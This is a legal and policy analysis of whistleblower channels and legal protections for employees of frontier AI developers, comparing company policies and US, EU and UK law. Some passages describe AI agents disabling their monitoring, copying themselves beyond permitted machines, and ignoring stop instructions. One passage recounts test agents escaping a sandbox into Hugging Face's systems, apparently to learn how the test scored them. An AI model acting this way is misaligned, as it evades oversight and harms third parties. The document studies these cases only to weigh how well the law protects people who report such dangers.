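Google ranked first in November despite having no public whistleblowing policy, because survey answers count as evidence. Meta's score more than doubled by July, perhaps partly because it had started answering the survey. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only American company in the earlier edition that did not respond, and that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. But a company's openness in a survey does little to help an employee check her rights unless she can also read the policy.

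A company's survey answers can also describe broader protection than its rules provide. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for broad protection, but the passage it cited protects only reports to government agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all chose the highest option on investigators' independence, under which investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Because all four gave the same answer, it doesn't help an employee tell a strong system from a weak one.

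The July edition appears to contain at least one mistake. It gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although the policy it graded describes this and OpenAI scored 10 on the same item in November. A 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's, so the order of the top three companies means very little.

In July, no company earned a point for regularly measuring how well its system works, setting rules on how long to keep reports, keeping a secure record of cases, getting independent certification, or watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes. Companies may do some of these things privately, but none has shown that it keeps a record overseers could inspect.

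These scores are based on companies' documents and descriptions of themselves, not on what happens to people who report. The July edition assesses reporting culture separately. It calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says they are "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent. Google received 9 out of 10 that month for exempting safety reports from its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. A few months later, DeepMind staff in Britain found the clause with no end date in their contracts. An exemption in an internal policy might protect them legally, but it cannot reassure employees who have read only their contracts.

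### The campaign for published policies

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including academics, lawyers and former AI company employees. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes three levels of transparency. At level 0, a company says it has a policy and may give a phone number. At level 1, it publishes the rules in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least level 1. None has reached level 2.

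Anthropic has come closest to the highest level in one respect. It commits in its policy to monitoring the reporting process and to internal and external reviews. AIWI notes that the company had already shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has not promised to publish figures on the system's use regularly.

The main argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that employees need to know the rules before they are in trouble. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and says that a large share did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One survey respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does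 not say how many people it interviewed, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. Still, the former insider described a real obstacle, which publication would avoid because employees can read a public web page without their managers finding out.

Other industries have shown that publication is practical. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. Publishing a policy also lets critics find its weaknesses. Transformer, for example, criticised the first version of OpenAI's policy for running its channels through the legal team.

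The companies have said little to defend keeping their policies private. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked any company with a private policy to explain why. xAI left the explanation blank, and Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, replied that it expected to share more soon. Google said its policy was public and pointed to its code of conduct, but acknowledged that several internal policies also applied. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies and received no reply. One company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

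Publishing a company's policy lets employees read it without having to ask, which they may be least willing to do when they most need the text. A company could reasonably object that a good document does not prove that managers follow it, that lawyers need time to prepare it for release, and that critics may seize on one badly worded sentence. These drawbacks are modest compared with the benefit to employees.

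Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep a whistleblowing policy private. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they feared the laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later supported California's statute. That fear is about what employees might reveal under the law. Publishing a policy that describes who receives reports and how quickly they must reply gives competitors nothing useful.

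### What the law requires of the channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for "covered employees", whose work involves critical safety risks. They can use it to report, in good faith, certain catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Illinois measure, SB 315, contains the same requirements.

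According to AIWI, the California law also requires the company to report whistleblowing activity to its officers and directors every quarter, notify employees of their rights every year, and use a separate process when a report concerns senior leaders. The quarterly reports would bring the engineer's case to the directors' attention. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not expressly promise any of these measures or the monthly updates, though the company may provide them in practice. OpenAI does go beyond the law by opening its anonymous line to everyone who works for it.

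SB 53 could partly close the gap in OpenAI's treatment of safety concerns. If the engineer is a covered employee and reports a danger the Act covers, the company owes her monthly updates whichever of its two labels it gives her report. If her concern is serious but falls outside the Act, she depends on OpenAI's policy and has no deadline.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of many EU laws and requires most organisations with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. California's monthly updates do not guarantee such an explanation, but a reporter under the EU directive may wait much longer for any news of the investigation. Neither law gives reporters an appeal within the company.

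The directive also limits who may learn the reporter's identity. In its appendix for EU staff, OpenAI promises not to reveal it beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. In its main policy, OpenAI promises only to limit the sharing of information to a small number of people who need it. An employee in Dublin therefore has a stricter written promise than a colleague in San Francisco who uses the same Integrity Line.

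The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, encourages companies to publicise their whistleblower policies. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include annual reminders about the policy and making it readily available to workers, "such as by publishing it on their website" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

### The channels compared

The table records published rules for OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it relies mainly on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, and "none known" means no public source describes the feature. The table leaves out duties that the law adds.

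| Company | Independence | Anonymity | Deadlines | Appeal | Scope | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance team; its independence from executives is unclear | Yes, with two-way messages | For misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days. For safety concerns: none | None | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | None |
| Anthropic | In December 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerned him | Yes, with two-way messages | None known | None known | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other policies are private | Some information through METR; no regular figures |
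| Google DeepMind | Company says investigators can act without management's approval | Company says yes, with technical protection | Company claims 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to decide | Company claims escalation if it misses deadlines; wider rights unclear | Company says it includes safety concerns that break no rule | None |
| Meta | Planned AI procedure sends reports to executives, among others | Planned for AI reports | None known | None known | Planned: breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers | None |
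| xAI | Company says investigators can act without management's approval | Yes, but no technical protection specified | None | None known | Violations of law | None |

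## How grave must a danger be before the law protects a report of it?

OpenAI's policy covers any good-faith safety concern, however small the danger, but the law protects fewer reports. Some statutes protect workers only when they report a breach of law. Others also cover reports of a serious enough danger, and California's law for frontier developers defines seriousness partly by the number of casualties. Kumar and Santoro left open how grave a danger must be, but legislators have had to set thresholds, which differ widely.

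The laws compared here all require only a reasonable belief, and the threshold determines what that belief must be about.

### Laws that cover only violations

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate statutes for different sectors, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that they vary significantly. Most protect private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that these statutes generally don't cover AI safety warnings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. An engineer at a listed AI developer might be able to use it if the company had falsely told investors that it had run certain tests. But she would have to present her concern about a dangerous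 model as a report of shareholder fraud.

Most state laws also protect only reports of violations. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. She may report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The violation can be trivial, but the section does not protect a report of a lawful plan, even one that could kill people.

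California's SB 53 has made the older section 1102.5 much more useful to AI workers by turning some of their employers' promises into legal duties. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year and it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Breaking a promise in the framework is therefore illegal, and section 1102.5 protects any of the developer's California-based employees who report it.

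The engineer whose company skipped its safety tests may therefore have a violation to report. If the company is large and promised the tests in its framework, she can report the breach without showing that the model is dangerous. If it made the promise only in a speech, she would have to argue that the speech was a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids. However, a company can reduce what its staff may report by promising less, as with Anthropic's rewritten policy.

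### Breaches of the EU AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for such reports since August 2026. The directive also covers former workers, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract would have to rely on American law.

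The directive sets no minimum number of casualties, and the AI Act's duties are broad. A company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the EU's AI Office gives it a waiver. Developers that sign the Code of Practice to comply must assess and manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a developer ignores a danger that it has a legal duty to assess, evidence of the danger is also evidence of a breach. A whistleblower law that covers only violations can therefore protect many warnings about danger if the legal duties are broad enough.

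Companies that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about such risks on reasonable grounds. This promise does not depend on a breach or on any number of deaths. But it is made to regulators, and an employee may not be able to enforce it herself.

### A "substantial and specific danger"

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects American federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger involves no lawbreaking. It also protects reports of lawbreaking, abuses of authority, and gross mismanagement or waste. The Act covers most of the civil service but excludes political appointees and some staff with significant policy duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

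In 1978 a Senate committee illustrated the last phrase with two examples. The law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment.

The case of Teresa Chambers, who led the United States Park Police, was harder for the courts. In 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that her force's shortage of money and officers put the public at risk. The Department of the Interior dismissed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, treated her warning as a policy disagreement. In its view, the law protected such a disagreement only if no reasonable person could defend the policy.

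In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an employee who reports a danger need not show that the policy behind it is beyond reasonable debate. That test applies to claims of gross mismanagement. A defensible policy can still create a danger, and an employee who reveals the danger may deserve protection even if she also dislikes the policy. If the same standard applied to AI workers, an employer could not defeat a warning about a rushed launch merely by showing that reasonable managers might have launched too.

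The court named three factors for judging whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify;
- when the harm may occur, since harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future;
- what the harm would be.

The first two factors affect whether the danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial. The court gave no formula for combining them, so it is unclear how far a terrible outcome can make up for a low probability.

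Two years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit applied these factors in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Chambers had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers were on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because it identified a serious harm that had already happened and gave a cause. Her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. The court did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more in the next budget, because the figure revealed no danger. It also found that employees who had won earlier cases had offered specific evidence of past harm or described in detail circumstances that made harm likely soon.

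Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But Chambers won by citing accidents that had already happened, and many AI warnings concern harm nobody has yet seen. A researcher who warned that AI might escape human control in the next 20 years would probably fail the test. She would have a much better chance if she reported that a model due for release on Friday had disabled its monitoring software in a trial on Tuesday.

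The standard applies to some private companies that take federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* reproduces a provision that protects reports of a substantial and specific danger "related to the implementation or use of covered funds". A law with that wording could protect an engineer who reported a danger in federally funded work, but not one who reported the same danger in a commercial product.

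The difference between public and private workers' protections is especially awkward when both test the same models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review before release (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A civil servant who discovered a dangerous flaw during a review could invoke the Whistleblower Protection Act, but a company engineer who had discovered the same flaw a month earlier could not.

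### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 adds protection for warnings about danger, even when there has been no violation. It protects only the Act's "covered employees", who assess or manage risk. They may report that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The report may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to act.

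The wording resembles the federal standard, but its last five words raise the threshold considerably. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, which Kodama and Chen summarise as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, autonomous murder, assault, extortion or theft, and evasion of control by developers or users. A model that gives fatal medical advice to 100 people in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, even though the total number of deaths would exceed 50.

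Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 53 covers only staff whose job includes assessing risk, which is a serious restriction. Suppose a technician who maintains the company's servers notices a model copying itself to machines it should not be able to reach. If this breaks the company's framework, the older section of the Labor Code protects her report. If it breaks no rule, SB 53 does not protect her, even though she may be the first to see the problem, because assessing risk is not part of her job.

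Protecting only risk staff may leave a well-founded warning unprotected because of its author's job title. The restriction has some justification, since risk staff know what the tests mean and a technician may mistake an authorised backup for an escape. But the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with careless reports, and it can take the reporter's expertise into account, as the court did with Chambers.

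Any California-based employee can report a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" is still too harsh a word for the law as a whole. But the law is weak at protecting warnings about dangers that break no law, which is the protection the signatories of the 2024 letter most wanted.

### Illinois and New York

According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 matches California's requirements for internal channels. But a duty to run a channel does not by itself forbid retaliation, so Illinois workers may not have all of California's protections.

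New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen call it quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. They describe no whistleblower provision in it. New York workers may have less need of one, because Sayidali and colleagues say that state laws mostly protect only reports of violations, with New York as the exception. The Act will also impose new duties on developers, which will give their staff more violations to report.

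### What Congress was considering in December 2026

No federal AI whistleblower law had passed by 1 December 2026. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, without requiring that their jobs involve risk or that their employer train frontier models. They could report three kinds of problem:

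1. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
2. a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology;
3. a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second category has the lowest threshold. A worker who finds that outsiders could copy a leading model does not have to show that anyone would try, or that the theft would injure anybody. The third category resembles the standard for federal employees, but the words "failure to appropriately respond" are new.

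Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete those words. They argue that a worker would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They somewhat overstate the burden. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation, so a worker would only have to show that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate.

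Their objection is stronger for the first report of a danger. If the engineer tells her manager about a flaw as soon as she discovers it, the company has had no chance to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to. The bill's wording therefore gives her a clearer claim to protection if she waits. A law meant to bring dangers to light early should protect the first report at least as well as a later one.

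The bill would also leave some reports of state violations without federal protection. A worker who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that the breach also violated federal law or fit one of the bill's other categories. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, and to protect people who help another worker to report or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

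The bill also leaves a gap for external evaluators, who may see that a developer has published only its favourable results. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for her work, but evaluators work for their own organisations, and often the developer does not pay them. The developer could therefore end an evaluator's access to its models without being her employer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a private AI system or safety information.

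The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a precedent for AI evaluators. The Department of Labor read it narrowly at first and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the Act also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. AI evaluators would fare better if Congress settled from the start whether the law covers them.

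Grassley's bill went to the Senate committee responsible for health, education and labour. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. The amendment's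 introduction does not mean that either version includes it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push at the end of that month to add limits on chip exports, so the whistleblower amendment was competing with that proposal for attention and votes.

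The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would regulate AI developers directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors and lists the bill's main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. None of these protects a worker who reports a danger, but each would create a federal duty, and she could report violations of it under California's older law or, if Congress passed it, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

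The federal bill could also affect the state laws she relies on now. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state AI laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Under that version, SB 53's whistleblower section should survive unless Congress passes stronger protection. But "less stringent" is hard to apply to laws that differ in several ways. A federal law might require stricter audits than California's but not protect whistleblowers, and a developer could argue that it replaced the whole state Act. Congress could prevent this argument by expressly preserving state whistleblower protections.

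The same two representatives earlier drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Sayidali and colleagues say this draft contained its own whistleblower protections.

### Thirty injuries, sixty injuries and a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths

Suppose a risk researcher at a large developer in California studies an AI agent that will soon help to run chemical plants, and finds that it sometimes ignores instructions to stop. Her evidence might support one of three conclusions. The first is that the agent will probably cause an accident within months that seriously injures 30 people. The second is the same, except that the accident seriously injures 60. The third is that there is a 2% chance the agent kills 10,000 people, and otherwise nothing happens. In each case, her evidence is good and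 the company has broken no law.

| Feared incident | Laws that cover only violations | Federal employees' standard, if it applied to her | SB 53's danger provision | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 serious injuries, likely soon | No | Probably | No | Probably, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond |
| 60 serious injuries, likely soon | No | Probably | Yes | Probably, on the same condition |
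| 2% chance of 10,000 deaths | No | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain, on the same condition |

The EU directive would cover any of the three only if the danger was evidence of a breach. It often would be, since a developer that knew of the third risk and did nothing about it would struggle to show that it had met its duty to manage risk.

The federal standard does not distinguish between 30 injuries and 60. A court that accepted an increase in traffic accidents as a substantial danger would be unlikely to dismiss 30 serious injuries at a chemical plant. SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50, and the researcher would often be unable to tell whether a danger met it, because the number of people hurt could depend on the wind or the time of day. If she thought 30 injuries most likely but saw a one-in-five chance of more than 50, she could argue that this was a material risk of a catastrophe.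 But she would be safer leaving the lower figure out of her report, which is a bad incentive when the authorities need her honest estimate.

The laws divide differently on the 2% case. Its expected toll is 200 deaths, far worse than 60 injuries, so a ranking by expected harm would put this report first. The case easily exceeds SB 53's casualty figure, and the Act sets no minimum probability beyond requiring that the risk be foreseeable and material. Under the Chambers factors, however, an employer would argue that a harm with a 2% chance of happening is improbable.

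The Senate committee's reactor example suggests a reply. The committee thought that an engineer who reported an inadequate cooling system deserved protection, even though the system might run for years without a disaster. She would be reporting a defect that already existed. The researcher can do the same by reporting that the agent ignores instructions to stop, and when and how often it does so. Her 2% is then an estimate of the chance of disaster from a fault that others can check. If she had only a feeling that there was a 2% chance of disaster, she should fail the test, just as she should if her feeling were about 60 injuries.

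### Could anyone have warned about Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test scored them.

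Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government body. They think the answer is unclear and depends a good deal on who she was and what she knew. Suppose she worked on OpenAI's servers in San Francisco and warned in June that the agents could probably get out.

The Labor Code's section on violations would have protected her if she reasonably believed that the test arrangements broke OpenAI's published framework. Without such a breach, she would have had to identify another law. It is hard to say whether a company breaks the law when its agents attack another company without instructions, and a server engineer could hardly be expected to know before the attack.

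SB 53's danger provision would not have covered her, because she did not work on risk. A colleague who did would have come closer to being protected, because the Act lists autonomous cyberattacks. But he would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company would not normally give him that. He might have argued that other businesses download software from Hugging Face, so an attack could spread to many of them. The total damage could then reach $1 billion, but he would have needed evidence that the agents were likely to tamper with what those businesses downloaded.

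In Europe, a similar employee would have had no enforceable protection for a report under the AI Act, because that protection began in August, shortly after the break-in. But by signing the Code of Practice, OpenAI had already promised not to retaliate against people who gave the authorities information about cyber and loss-of-control risks. This promise matched her warning more closely than any of the statutes did, although she might not have been able to enforce it.

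The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have helped the server engineer more than SB 53, because it covers every employee and sets no casualty figure, but she might still have lost. Its category for security lapses concerns people acquiring AI technology, while she feared that the technology would get out and attack others. She would have had to connect a break-in at a private company with public safety, public health or national security to use the danger category. A prediction that agents would attack a hospital easily meets that requirement, but a prediction that they would search another company's servers for the answers to a test may not.

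She also could not have described the vulnerability, because nobody knew of it. If she had said only that clever agents sometimes escape, a court might have compared her with the environmental employee who thinks her agency should do more. Her case would have been stronger if she could show that the agents were running without certain safeguards, that they had already probed the boundaries of the test environment, and that the next round would begin within days. It is reasonable to require such details, but the casualty figure is harder to justify, since the same facts would have warranted an investigation whether she expected the agents to reach one company or a hundred.

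### False alarms and exposed secrets

A low threshold protects more mistaken reports, and somebody has to check them. Suppose it brings a regulator 180 extra reports a year, each takes 40 hours to examine, and three reveal real dangers that nobody else would have reported. The extra work takes 7,200 hours, roughly a year's work for four people, or 2,400 hours for each danger found. That would be worthwhile if each danger could seriously injure 30 people, but not if the extra reports caused the only investigator who understood the models to miss the most serious ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but the burden of checking would have to be very large to outweigh the harm from even a few such accidents.

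Raising the casualty threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms, because it excludes true reports of smaller dangers along with false ones. An employee who mistakenly fears that a model will kill a million people meets California's threshold, while a colleague with excellent evidence that it will injure 30 does not. Rules about evidence work better. The law can require a reasonable belief and a specific account of the danger, and investigators can quickly close reports that lack both.

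A mistaken report that a model is unsafe may also delay a launch or damage a manager's career. But protecting the reporter does not require anyone to believe her, and a regulator can examine her claim in confidence before ordering the company to act.

The risk that a report will reveal sensitive information is harder to dismiss. When Chambers told the Post that two officers were patrolling a road that needed four, she also told potential criminals how thin the patrols were, and her department accused her of revealing sensitive security information. Reports about AI can have the same problem. Someone who wants to show that a model will help users make a biological weapon may need to include the questions that got past its safeguards, and those questions would be useful to a terrorist.

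A high gravity threshold does little about this, because the reports that pass it often contain the most dangerous evidence. It makes more sense to control where the evidence goes, with stricter tests for disclosures to wider audiences, and to give regulators secure ways to receive it. An employee can also leave out details that investigators do not need at first. The chemical plant researcher could tell the attorney general's office that the agent ignores commands to stop, and how often, without attaching the model or instructions for reproducing the fault. There is little reason to withhold legal protection from such a report until the expected number of injured passes 50.

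## When may an employee take a concern outside the company?

The chemical plant researcher could write to the attorney general's office or to a newspaper. European laws tend to set stricter conditions for protection as the audience widens, because published information can't be made confidential again.

A legislature can make the conditions stricter by requiring better evidence, by requiring the employee to tell a narrower audience first, or by protecting only disclosures about more serious matters. British law does all three, while protection under EU law depends mainly on whom the employee has already told. American statutes for private companies mostly list the permitted recipients and leave disclosures to anyone else unprotected.

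The size of an audience is only a rough guide to the harm a disclosure may do. An employee who explains a model's design to one engineer at a rival company may harm the developer more than one who tells a million newspaper readers that the developer skipped a test. But most of those readers owe the developer no confidentiality and cannot fix the problem.

### Britain's graded conditions

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other failings. The danger does not have to break any law. Workers must also reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest. A worker who tells her employer does not have to show anything else.

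In Britain, an employee who takes a concern to a regulator must choose one that the government has "prescribed" for the subject, and she must reasonably believe that her information and any allegation in it are substantially true. An engineer in London who hears from a colleague that nobody ran the promised tests can tell her company at once, but she should look at the test log before she tells a regulator. She may also struggle to find the right regulator, because Britain has no general one for AI, and an untested model that writes code does not obviously fall under the authorities for workplace safety or personal data.

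The conditions are much stricter if she goes to a newspaper or any other outsider. She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. At least one of these must also apply:

- she reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for reporting to it or to a prescribed regulator;
- there is no prescribed regulator, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence;
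- she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed regulator.

Even then, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers whom the employee told, how serious the failing is, whether it is likely to continue, and what the employer did about any earlier report. If the failing is "exceptionally serious", the employee can skip the earlier steps but must still act reasonably.

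Under these rules, one earlier report can be enough to show that ordinary remedies have failed. However, the tribunal judges whether a worker's disclosure was reasonable only after she has made it, so she cannot know for certain beforehand whether she may call a journalist.

### The EU's choice between company and regulator

Under the EU's 2019 directive, a worker may use the internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage her to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and she sees no risk of retaliation, but she keeps her protection if she goes to the authority first. In either case, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it.

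Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive sets extra conditions for public disclosure. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and the authority has not taken appropriate action in time. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If she gives her company three months and the authority then takes six, she will have waited nine months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

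She does not have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. An agent that can disable its monitoring and will go into wider use on Friday could fit this exception. She may also skip the authority if reporting to it would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success. The directive's examples are cases where someone may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. It is less clear whether she could skip an honest authority where nobody understands the model.

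The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and any relevant format. The reporter can remain anonymous, receive updates and answer follow-up questions. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities, so the engineer could use the tool before telling her manager. She should describe the missing tests as a breach of a particular duty under the Act, because the tool is not meant for general concerns about AI.

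### Two leaks before the Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office had given a newspaper two letters. One, from the deputy speaker of parliament, appeared to press prosecutors over a case against police officers accused of mistreating detainees. The office dismissed him. The court held that this violated his freedom of expression, and it examined six matters:

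1. whether he had another effective way to raise the problem;
2. how strong the public interest in the information was;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. how much damage the disclosure did;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. how severe the penalty was.

The court expected an employee to go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only if that was clearly impracticable. Guja's office had no procedure for reporting irregularities, and his superior had known about the pressure for months without visibly resisting it. The court therefore considered the state of the institution as well as Guja's conduct in leaking, as Ceva and Bocchiola recommend.

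In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied these criteria to a private firm's documents. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had given a journalist 16 documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, reasoning that the harm to his employer outweighed what the documents added to a debate already under way. The European court disagreed by twelve votes to five.

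The tax arrangements in *Halet* were legal. The judges accepted that the public may have an interest in unlawful conduct, lawful but reprehensible conduct, and matters that provoke serious debate about whether they harm the public. That interest generally weakens in that order. The engineer's evidence of a broken safety promise could therefore be of public interest even if the company had broken no law. But the judges also considered the harm to the firm's clients and to professional secrecy, so publishing a customer's data along with the test log would weaken her case.

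The Strasbourg test adapts to new situations better than a list of recipients, but it is hard for an employee to predict the result before disclosing. Halet leaked the documents in 2012 and won more than ten years later. The Convention also binds states rather than companies, so an employee of a private developer has to show that a national authority or court failed to protect her. Britain is still a party to the Convention, but the United States never was.

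### America's approved recipients

*Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) shows how American law can reverse the European order. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the act's protection did not cover him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission and he had told only his own company.

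Employees like Somers have some protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers internal reports of shareholder fraud. But an employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, which Somers had not done, and the remedies are smaller. A careful lawyer would therefore tell a client to report to the Commission before she tells her manager, or at the same time. This will matter to more AI staff as developers sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) described Anthropic in November as preparing for its Wall Street debut.

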